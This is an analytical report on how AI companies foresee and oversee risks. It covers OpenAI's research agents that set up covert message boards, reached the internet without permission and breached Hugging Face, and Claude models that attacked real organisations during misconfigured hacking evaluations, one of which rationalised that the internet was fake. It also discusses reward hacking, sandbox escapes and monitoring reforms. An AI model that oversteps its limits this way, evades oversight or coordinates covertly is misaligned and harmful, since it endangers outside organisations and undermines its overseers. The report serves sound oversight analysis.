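Staff at OpenAI learned of the message board at least twice before the attack. The first time was in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using it and saw agents on the internet without permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the board's existence was not apparent to the leaders who handled the July outage. Several OpenAI researchers also told METR that the models involved had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. But they were speaking in late July and August, so they may not have known this in May.

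OpenAI has not identified the internal team. If it was a safety team, it had found a precursor but had no effective route to the people who could act on it. If it was an engineering team, it may have had no duty to tell a safety team. OpenAI had just acknowledged this type of risk in its governance framework dated 28 May, which extended risk assessments in some cases to models used inside the company because a model might circumvent oversight. It is unclear whether those cases included research models in training or under test.

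The responders on 27 June knew more than the internal team had. After a security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network, they traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test. They could see that the agents were using the message board and moving through the network. On-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats this as one of several signs that OpenAI failed to act on.

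The staff had the information and some say over whether to stop, but OpenAI has not published the reasons for their decision. The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains that the technical report includes essentially none of the employees' reasoning, and the omission matters most for this decision. Responders may have thought that a hacking test was supposed to produce hacking. They may also have judged the activity harmless as long as it stayed within the research network. Better rules would help in the first case, and better information about the agents' internet access would help in the second.

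When the shared service failed on 4 July, responders found that agents had taken it over completely. They took it offline, removed the credentials the agents had shared, blocked the known weaknesses and, on 6 July, reported the flaw to the company that makes the software. The responders repaired the software fault competently, but the leaders did not see why the communication among agents mattered, so they treated the break-in as the result of one flaw and allowed the tests to resume. Agents were back on the internet by another route on 8 July. If the leaders had known that agents had got online in May, set up a board and taken over the service after its discovery, they would have had reason to expect another attempt.

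Nothing in OpenAI's account shows that any of these signs reached the Preparedness team or the Safety Advisory Group before the attack. OpenAI mentions the advisory group and the board's Safety and Security Committee only when describing the later review of the repairs. Both bodies mainly judge whether models are safe to release or develop further, and the research model was never a candidate for release.

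OpenAI also had evidence that nobody had analysed before the attack. When it later reviewed the written reasoning of models from past training runs, it found that agents' attempts to probe their environment beyond what the task allowed had increased over one run that contributed to the research model. Serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had also risen sharply. Aviation regulators would call this trend proactive data. A unit with the right to read these records and the staff to do so could have reported the trend before the July tests.

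Two other conditions that OpenAI later blamed were also measurable beforehand. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and ExploitGym's creators had warned that some might be impossible. These 198, 22% of the total, made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also deliberately trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. It called the combination "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The combination may have been unexpected, but different parts of the company already knew about the individual conditions.

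### How OpenAI learned of the attack

Accounts of how OpenAI learned of its loss of control seem to conflict. According to the California complaint, OpenAI claimed that it found out only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) instead credits OpenAI's own monitoring with raising the alarm, about a week after the event. The dates in OpenAI's technical report show how accurate each account is.

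Hugging Face discovered the attack first. On 16 July it published a notice that blamed an autonomous AI agent, but it did not know which model was involved. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face also did not know who was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI does not seem to have suspected at this point that its own agents were the attackers.

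On 19 July OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual account activity in the company's research systems, triggered by the agents, which were by then attacking OpenAI itself. OpenAI saw no link to Hugging Face until the next day, when responders found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. On 21 July OpenAI announced that it was responsible.

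So OpenAI learned from its own alarm that it had lost control, and from Hugging Face's public notice that an attack had taken place. It needed evidence from both companies to connect the two. The complaint conflates these steps, but it is right that Hugging Face found the attack first, and OpenAI's alarm responded to different activity. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI might have taken longer to learn what they had done.

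The response on 19 July also showed limits in OpenAI's ability to stop tests quickly. The alarm came at 12:03 UTC, but responders did not begin shutting down the ExploitGym tests until 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. At 14:43, agents read 956 secrets in OpenAI's cloud systems, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alarm. Responders had to work out which tests were involved before they could stop them, and OpenAI did not yet have a company-wide tool for halting tests by type.

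### California's claim that the attack was foreseeable

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, the Attorney General of California, sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. In the complaint he argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks, failed to follow its own policies and put rapid development ahead of safety. He also states that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing.

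No court has tested these allegations. Bonta makes them "on information and belief", the usual legal wording for claims that a plaintiff believes but has not yet proved. He also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages, so he may know less about events inside the company than his confident wording suggests.

The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* contrasts the allegations with OpenAI's earlier statements, in which it called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger safeguards. OpenAI gave its fullest answer on whether the attack was foreseeable in August, also before the suit. It said that it had tested and validated the environment, and that the agents had broken out by combining previously unknown flaws. But it was not entirely consistent about the warning signs. It wrote in its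 technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a post published the same day that they "should have".

Hindsight bias would make the attack look more predictable to the Attorney General, to OpenAI's own investigators and to anyone who reads the dates in order. The table above is also a product of hindsight, since somebody selected its events from an enormous number of agent actions because of what happened later. A fair test is what a well-informed person could have predicted at the time. On 28 June, someone who knew what the internal team and the responders had each seen could reasonably have written: "If we keep running these tests with the same safeguards, agents will reach the internet without permission again within a month." That prediction would have been dated, specific and correct, and it would not have taken much insight, because the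 same thing had already happened in May.

Predicting that hundreds of agents would break into a named company's production systems would have been far harder. Agents had tried to use Hugging Face in May, but there is no record that anyone noticed. One of the three outside investigators titled a piece in Planned Obsolescence *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. This admission carries some weight because hindsight bias tends to make events seem more predictable than they were. But before the attack, this investigator had not seen OpenAI's records from May and June, so the surprise mostly shows how the event looked to an expert without access to them.

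Bonta's argument is only that harm of this general kind was likely given how OpenAI ran its tests, and the events of May and June support it. METR had also documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving at all the major AI companies, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports. "Entirely" still goes too far, because a responder on 27 June who knew only about the activity inside the research network had much weaker grounds for expecting an attack on outsiders than a reader of the complaint does.

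Other developers had similar failures. Anthropic and Meta both disclosed after July that their models had hacked real systems during tests. OpenAI could say that the danger was hard to foresee because the whole industry underestimated it. A critic could answer that the companies were competing, so they all had the same reason not to look for it.

The figure of 80 is hard to interpret because the introduction to the complaint does not define a loss of control or state how many of the cases happened before 11 July. If most came before the attack, OpenAI had a long record of containment failures, and a safety unit with access to all of them could have estimated how often they happened and how serious they were becoming. If OpenAI found most of them afterwards, when it was monitoring far more activity, the number mainly reflects better detection. The cases may also range from a single blocked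 request to the seizure of a server. Responders who had seen dozens of trivial cases might reasonably have treated one more as routine, which would explain the decision of 27 June but not excuse it.

### What OpenAI changed

The widest change is in monitoring. OpenAI now requires automatic monitoring of written reasoning in all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra-class models, the requirement also covers all other tool use. Before July, OpenAI focused this monitoring on its employees' use of coding agents, though it also covered many large training runs.

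The new rule greatly improves access, because a safety team no longer has to rely on an engineer who happens to notice a message board. It helps the team anticipate risks only if somebody studies the alerts for trends, as OpenAI did with old training runs after the attack.

OpenAI claims that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the company has also said that, for its review, it used hindsight to improve the monitor's ability to spot the behaviours from this incident. The monitor should therefore be good at finding this attack, and the claim is little evidence of how well it would find a different one or how many false alarms it would raise.

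A new OpenAI rule gives responders more power to stop work after a severe alert, such as one for a violation of a critical security boundary. Responders are paged at any hour and can end the experiment, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June the responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so they would have had to pause the test under this rule if the system had classed the alert as severe. OpenAI is also building tools to halt whole categories of tests at once, and eventually wants to shut down severe cases automatically. The rule may be difficult to sustain, because researchers who lose time to false alarms will press for a higher threshold.

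OpenAI is also rewriting its procedures for reporting misbehaviour by models. It promises triggers based on severity, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and a list of the teams that must take part in a response. It also says it will settle who may pause an activity, isolate a system or approve a restart. Under such a procedure, the team that saw the message board in May would have had to report it and would have had someone to report it to. This change comes closest to giving safety staff a proper access right. In August, however, OpenAI described most of it as work in progress and had not said which unit could refuse a restart, a power that would have mattered when the tests resumed on 7 July.

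Some measures would reduce harm even if nobody foresaw it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI has tightened sandboxes, network access and permissions across its research systems. Stronger isolation limits the harm from a safety unit's mistakes, though it gives the unit no new information or authority. Relying on isolation alone would be unwise, since OpenAI had also trusted the sandbox that failed.

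The most promising change for foresight is a requirement to justify large training runs in advance. On 18 August OpenAI said it was strengthening its monitoring, alignment and containment safeguards across all stages of training. It wanted more evidence from smaller runs and tests that the models behaved as intended before it restarted its largest planned run. OpenAI has since turned to safety cases before large training runs, with a safety review at each stage. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

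A safety case for the July tests would have had to argue that the agents could not reach the internet or communicate with one another. Anyone who checked that claim properly would have asked for evidence from earlier tests and might have found the May sighting and the June alarm. Staff would also have had to state their confidence in writing beforehand, leaving a record that could be compared with what happened. The review could still fail if the reviewers relied on the same incomplete information as the leaders who approved the July restart, so it depends on the reporting rules and the monitoring.

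Reviews during development also cover models that a release process misses. The research model behind the attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so a rule for large training runs would probably have covered it. How much power the reviews give reviewers depends on who can reject a safety case. If the chief executive has the final say on training runs, as on safeguards, reviewers will know more and have to take a position earlier, but they will still be unable to stop a run themselves.

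## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and risk reports

At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, a safety officer called the Responsible Scaling Officer shares the final decision that OpenAI leaves to its chief executive. Anthropic first published its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk in September 2023. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, makes the officer responsible for carrying out the rules.

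### What the officer may decide

The officer approves decisions to develop or deploy a model when they depend on Anthropic's risk assessments. The officer also reviews major contracts, checks that the Responsible Scaling Policy has enough resources, proposes changes to it, and decides what it means in doubtful cases. For each of Anthropic's regular Risk Reports, internal experts write a draft and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the officer then receive both, and decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for the company's plans.

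This gives the officer the power to decide, which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does not have. The strength of that power depends on what happens when the chief executive and the officer disagree, and the policy has no rule for that. The policy also does not say who the officer reports to, set a term of office or protect the officer from dismissal. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, who took over from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder and then chief technology officer. Founders may be hard to overrule, but both men also helped to lead the research whose risks they had to judge.

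Staff who suspect that the company has broken the policy can report it, anonymously if they wish, to the officer or to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. A complaint about the officer must be able to reach a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate, keep a record and protect the person from retaliation. In February 2026 it also gave staff a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation, according to its page on the policy's history. These channels are good for exposing broken rules but less suited to precursors, because an engineer who sees a model behave strangely may have no breach to report.

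The board receives a quarterly summary of all such reports, and prompt notice of any that Anthropic confirms and considers a material safety risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that elects some of Anthropic's directors, gets regular briefings on training, tests and safeguards. Both bodies also see each Risk Report and the internal criticism of it, but only after the chief executive and the officer approve the report. Both must also approve it if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other companies already create.

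Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and the choice of reviewers needs its approval. The newsletter writer thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not demanded a review of the August 2026 report, and thought it should demand one next time.

### The February 2026 rewrite

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to not training or deploying a model without adequate safeguards. If a model needed stronger protection than the company could immediately provide, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required it to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, dropped the unconditional commitment. Anthropic now publishes recommendations for the whole industry alongside more modest plans for itself, and says it cannot promise to follow the recommendations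 unilaterally.

Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose the ability to do safety research on the strongest models.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a model that could dramatically speed up AI research. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own protections are as good. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. It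 says it may also pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so.

Critics objected that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions, a point thezvi repeated in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The research organisation GovAI was more forgiving. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it judged that being honest about constraints was better than making commitments a company will not keep, and thought the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic applied the changes and how competitors reacted.

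The change has advantages and drawbacks for a safety analysis unit. Under the old rule, managers had agreed in advance to what would follow from a finding that a model had crossed a threshold. Now two executives weigh that finding as one part of an argument. However, a rule that stops the company whenever a test comes out badly gives everyone a reason to conclude that the test did not come out badly.

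The rewrite also introduced two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists dated goals for Anthropic's own safety work, and the company promises to grade its progress publicly. In February, for instance, it set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters that would match the combined efforts of all outside participants in its reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that it met the goal on 6 October 2026. Anthropic had stated moderate confidence that it would do so, which made this a specific forecast that could have failed, although it concerned the company's own work and Anthropic judged the result itself.

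Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In it, Anthropic must describe how its models could cause catastrophe, the evidence about each threat, the safeguards and the remaining risk. It must also explain why the benefits justify that risk, and review changes and lapses in its safeguards since the previous report. At least 200 employees see the full text, and the public gets a redacted version.

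### How one team challenges another

Anthropic tested this form of argument before its policy required it. In the summer of 2025 staff wrote a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, and the company published it that October. Sabotage meant harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might hide flaws in the code that trains its successors.

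Anthropic claimed that this risk was very low but not quite negligible. It was moderately confident that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and that the model could not carry out complex sabotage undetected. Anthropic did not think these two points were enough, so it also examined the most likely routes to harm one at a time.

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for flaws in the company's own safety methods and arguments, then reviewed the report. METR, which had no stake in the conclusion, wrote a separate review. Both accepted the overall rating. The disagreement was about the reasoning, and METR in particular did not endorse every argument for the conclusion.

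That kind of disagreement affects how long a rating stays valid. If a model is safe mainly because it lacks the skill to hide sabotage, the rating no longer applies once a more skilful model arrives. If it is safe because training has given it no dangerous goals, the rating may still hold after a large gain in ability. Two reviewers can therefore agree that today's risk is very low but expect quite different levels of risk from next year's model.

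The same pattern appeared in 2026, when METR questioned the method of an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low, as thezvi noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. In the August report, the case against serious sabotage consists of eight linked claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", such as the ability to reason or act without leaving visible signs. According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledged that many of the other claims would fail if this one did. He thought the claim was probably true for now but doubted some of the evidence. The evidence comes from tests, which a model with strong covert capabilities might be able to recognise.

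Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment and published the review in the report. One of Claude's concerns was that developers who know what a test measures may improve the test results without improving the model. A model's criticism can be useful, but a model is not an independent judge of its own trustworthiness.

The stress-testing team can talk to a report's writers every day, but it works for the same company. Outside reviewers can disagree without risk to anyone's job, but they see only what the company shows them. Neither group can make the final decision, and their comments go to the chief executive and the officer. Unless the Trust requests an outside review, the policy requires Anthropic to complete one only if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. In that case, the reviewers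 receive a nearly complete text, must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and can publish criticism as long as they reveal no confidential information.

### The ratings as forecasts

A reader could treat each risk rating as a forecast, with the following record in 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk | State of the evaluation breaches |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview: very low, but higher than for earlier models | The earliest took place in April |
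| June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5: low | Nobody had noticed them |
| July | Opus 5: very low | Anthropic found them on 24 July and disclosed them on 30 July |
| 14 August | All models in the Risk Report: low, up from very low | Public |
| September | Opus 5.5: low | Public |

The April wording comes from a summary by the blogger harshitrathod (2026). In the June system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that its assessment "remains that risk is low", yet two months later it announced a rise from "very low" to "low". The documents cover different models and may use the words loosely, but readers of the series cannot tell whether "low" in June was a warning.

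The breaches do not prove the "very low" ratings wrong, because those ratings concern a catastrophe and a few intrusions into company servers were far from that. Hardly any event could prove them wrong. If "very low" meant a one-in-a-thousand chance each year and "low" meant one in a hundred, observers would need centuries of experience to tell from outcomes which rating was correct.

Events can test Anthropic's reasoning, part of which was that its monitoring would catch a model that behaved badly. The breaches went unnoticed for about three months, and thezvi asked whether the company could still be so sure that it would notice. Anthropic could reply that its monitoring argument was mainly about Claude's work inside the company, while the breaches began in a partner's test environment. That reply would answer the logical objection, but it would also mean that the argument did not cover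 the environment where the breaches began.

Anthropic changed the rating because of uncertainty. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought its claims together still supported "very low" but chose "low" out of caution. The rating therefore changed after the incidents, and for this kind of failure it recorded what Anthropic had learned.

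Anthropic made a second, more embarrassing correction in August, when it disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without its filters against biological weapons, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported. The company therefore lowered its February assessment of itself. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) called this a quiet retroactive downgrade. The people who wrote the February assessment had overestimated the safeguard because nobody had told them, or perhaps nobody knew, that the filters were off, so even sound reasoning could have led them to the wrong conclusion.

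The August report also described how Anthropic had accidentally trained on material it tries to exclude, and how agents had worked unmonitored while they had access to sensitive resources. Anthropic's willingness to publish these lapses is evidence in favour of the reports. Even thezvi, who disagreed with many of the reports' arguments, came to think they were worth having because the company had revealed so much that it could have withheld.

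### Breaches during misconfigured evaluations

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three Claude models broke into three real organisations while attempting capture-the-flag exercises that involved Irregular, a company that builds security tests. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

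In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real but did not stop. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public library of Python software. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then ended the attack after concluding that the target was real.

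No internal warning led Anthropic to the incidents. After OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases on 23 July. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have accessed the internet, stopped all cybersecurity evaluations on the first day, and had identified all three incidents by the second. It notified the victims on 27 July. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the time of its announcement had not detected the activity.

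The search was quick, which shows that the evidence had been easy to find. Anthropic had the information from April but had not given anyone the task of looking through it. In late August, the company explained that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Reviewing a sample of transcripts can easily miss rare events. Six of the 141,006 runs involved a breach, or about one in 23,500. If Anthropic had picked a random share *f* of the transcripts, the chance of including at least one of the six would have been 1 − (1 − *f*)⁶, which is about 6% for a 1% sample and 47% for a 10% sample. These sample sizes are illustrative, because Anthropic has not published the size of its samples. A reviewer would also have had to recognise that the target in the transcript was a real company.

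Anthropic had described part of the problem beforehand. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview, published on 7 April, called the model the company's best aligned so far but warned that it could sometimes take concerning actions. After the breaches, Anthropic blamed motivated reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that it would have to act on, and recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both tendencies in earlier system cards. Mythos 5 clearly displayed the first. It reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that the internet was fake, partly because the date on the systems was 2026.

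Anthropic's August report lists eight routes to catastrophe, including backdoors in code, poisoned training data, a model's escape from the company, and interference with government decisions. According to thezvi, the same list had appeared before, and honest mistakes by a model are outside its scope. None of the eight covers a model that attacks a stranger's server because it mistakes the server for part of an exercise. Anthropic had described this behaviour in general terms, as OpenAI had in its warning about sandboxes, but the published lists of dangers did not link it to an evaluation accidentally connected to the internet.

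A safety unit in April could not fairly have been expected to predict a shared company name or a fake Python package. It could have predicted that if a partner runs thousands of hacking exercises and nobody checks the network, some run will eventually reach a real system. Testing the connection before each exercise would have prevented the harm even without that forecast. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Meta disclosed in August that a misconfiguration at the same partner had let Meta's model onto the internet. Developers might have found the weakness sooner if they had shared what they knew.

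On 30 July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. By 31 August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to both. The first explanation protected the safety ratings, because a configuration error is little evidence about the model itself. The transcripts better support the second, since Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising a real target.

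### What Anthropic paused and resumed

After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models train, for several weeks. By 31 August, both kinds of evaluation and most of the training had resumed. Some high-risk environments stayed closed until staff could examine them by hand or install a better monitor.

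The company resumed under new conditions. An automatic classifier now looks for attempts to escape a test environment or reach the internet unexpectedly, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Before each evaluation, outside evaluators who test unreleased models with weaker safeguards must check that the environment is sealed and the exercise is solvable. They must also give the model an instruction such as "You should not access the internet" instead of telling it that it has no access. The solvability check addresses a problem also seen in OpenAI's July tests, where agents looked outside the test environment when they could not complete an exercise.

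Anthropic's actions before July are more relevant to foresight. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after staff saw the model tailoring its answers to an imagined reviewer and padding them with disclaimers to earn a reward for honesty. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month because faulty environments were arriving faster than staff could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could collect by cheating, and reinstated the flagged ones only after repair.

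To test how much the checks had mattered, Anthropic later deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that invited cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while the company's released models did nothing as severe. The experiment is good evidence that cheating in training can lead to dangerous behaviour elsewhere, but weaker evidence that the April freeze prevented a disaster, because faulty environments made up a much larger share of the experiment than they would have of normal training.

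Also in early April, Anthropic's security team decided that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. It directed a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Few internal teams can stop product work because of a risk they anticipate. But the effort concentrated on Anthropic's own systems, where it blocked outgoing traffic from computing clusters by default. In its August account, the company wrote that the work had missed "evaluations—and third-party evaluations above all". The security team's warning was correct, and the first breaches occurred in the same month, in an environment that Anthropic did not run.

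### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. The share was under 1% in February and 26% in August. Anthropic meant the index to help measure the pace of AI development. It may serve as a leading indicator, or early warning, of an acceleration in which AI systems improve their successors so quickly that safety work cannot keep up.

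Anthropic needed such a measure because its older tests were no longer informative. The company said in its August report that AI had made its research significantly faster, though it did not believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident in that judgement because its most concrete tests were beginning to saturate, meaning that further gains in ability no longer raised the scores.

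The policy's threshold is based on the speed of progress, which is only loosely related to the share of work that the index measures. If Claude led a share *s* of the work and finished it instantly, while people did the rest at their old speed, research would go 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. A share of 26% would make research about 1.35 times as fast, and a share of 50% would double its speed. The real speedup could be higher, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or lower, because Claude's work takes time and people have to check it.

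Anthropic defines the threshold as two years' progress in AI capabilities within one year, compared with the rate expected without a significant contribution from AI. Doubling the speed of research would not necessarily be enough to reach it. If computing power and algorithms together normally give a ninefold gain each year, the company would need an 81-fold gain in one year. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the acceleration. In July Anthropic added that the threshold would not be crossed if overall progress was steady and seemed fast only in comparison with a world without AI tools.

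Anthropic has a stake in the index it produces. It decides which tasks to count, and has acknowledged that its own models did the rating. A model might overrate its own contribution or overlook the human judgement that made a task possible. The company's interests conflict, since a high figure appeals to investors but alarms regulators. An outsider could check a sample of the ratings with fairly little effort, and that would improve the index more than any refinement of the method.

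On 10 November, less than two months after publishing the index, Anthropic told the American securities regulator that it had met the threshold. Just over a week earlier, it had warned investors only that it might soon do so. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based the 10 November claim on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models. The claim is anticipation in the sense used here because it is dated and events could contradict it, at least if Anthropic publishes its rate of progress.

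The practical effect is uncertain. In a system card dated a day before the filing, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the company's direction. But Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if a model has crossed the threshold or the Trust requests one. Anthropic could argue that the duty has not yet begun, and the Responsible Scaling Officer settles doubtful readings of the policy.

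On 30 November Dario Amodei, the chief executive, announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next frontier model from November to January and move more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. If so, Anthropic slowed its main product line because of a forecast, eleven days after its shares began trading. Amodei attributed the decision to higher standards for safety and security, and did not say that the index, the officer or any particular unit had asked for it.

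## Meta's internal research on harm to teenagers

At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, the researchers who studied teenage users had unusually good access to users and data. They could survey tens of thousands of people and compare the answers with records of what those people had seen on the app. They presented their findings to colleagues in live sessions, and product managers and executives decided what, if anything, to change. The researchers had no approval power comparable to that of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer.

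Outsiders learned of this work because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, copied internal documents, which The Wall Street Journal (2021) used for a series of articles. Lawsuits have since made many more documents public. The company was called Facebook when Haugen left and changed its name to Meta in October 2021.

### Two studies from 2019

In October 2019 researchers presented a study of how teenagers talk about mental health and how they think Instagram affects theirs. According to *Research on Instagram and teens*, a summary of six leaked studies by the campaign group Fairplay, they held focus groups with 40 teenagers in Los Angeles and London and surveyed 2,503 teenage users online. They chose most of the focus group participants because of problems such as low mood, loneliness or poor body image. Meta's head of research, Raychoudhury (2021), gives the survey total as 2,605 before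 weighting in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*.

The figures that drew most attention were the percentages of teenagers who traced suicidal thoughts to Instagram, 13% in Britain and 6% in the United States. The newspaper reported these as shares of the teenagers who had had such thoughts, while Fairplay presents them as shares of all teenagers. According to the company, they were shares of the teenagers who blamed Instagram for at least one bad feeling. The survey asked which of a list of bad feelings the teenagers had had in the past month, and then whether any had started on Instagram. The researchers' chart left out everyone who had had none of the feelings or said that none had started there. In notes that Facebook added to the slides before releasing them, it put the number who traced suicidal thoughts to Instagram at 16, or about 1% of the whole sample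 (0.6%, on Raychoudhury's total). Sixteen people are too few for a national estimate, but they would have justified a larger study with a clearer question.

The second study, from November 2019, covered 22 difficult experiences, from family stress to body image. Fairplay counts 22,410 respondents in several countries, both adults and teenagers. The researchers asked each person about six of the experiences, picked at random. Those who reported one could then be asked further questions, including whether Instagram had made it better or worse. According to one slide's headline, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Raychoudhury objected that the figure applied only to girls who had reported such issues. She also published results for other problems.

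| Teenage girls who reported | Instagram made it better | No difference | Instagram made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Body image issues | 22% | 45.5% | 32.5% |

According to the notes in Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, fewer than 150 teenage girls answered the body image questions. If they had been a simple random sample of 150, the margin of error on the one-in-three figure would have been about 7.5 percentage points either way, or a range of 25% to 40%. The gap of about ten points between girls who felt worse and girls who felt better would have narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Body image was also the only one of 12 issues on which more girls reported harm than help, and when 12 issues are compared, one can stand out by chance.

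Meta's objection about sample size does not apply to its later research. In February 2021 it surveyed 50,590 people in ten countries, and 37% of teenage girls said they often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies or appearance. Meta's objection about causes applies to all the surveys. Respondents were judging Instagram's effect on themselves, which people do poorly, and 32% of teenage girls in the 2021 survey felt bad about their appearance independently of Instagram. An outside researcher at Digital Wellbeing agreed that the two 2019 presentations were no "smoking gun" and did not show that social media caused the problems.

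Facebook described one of the 2019 studies as "Instagram being proactive". The studies carry dates, and they looked for problems before any regulator asked. But they recorded how teenagers already felt, so they are closer to a collection of precursors than to a forecast that events could contradict. In public the company was more reassuring. Zuckerberg told a congressional hearing in March 2021 that, in the research he had seen, using social apps to connect with other people could benefit mental health. In May Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said the effect on teenagers' well-being was probably "quite small". The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had not given its research to academics or lawmakers who asked for it. Raychoudhury replied that the company had publicly discussed the good and bad effects of social media for more than a decade.

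### The proposed ban on cosmetic surgery filters

The best-documented case of how Meta handled a warning, up to the final decision, concerns filters that mimic the effects of cosmetic surgery on a user's face. The account comes from states that sued Meta and quoted its internal documents in their complaint. According to the Washington State Attorney General, staff consulted 21 independent experts around the world, who said the filters could seriously affect both users and those who saw the pictures. The experts thought children and people with a history of eating disorders or mental illness were especially vulnerable. The executive in charge of Instagram's public policy wrote to Zuckerberg that the people consulted were "nearly unanimous on the harm here", and staff proposed a ban.

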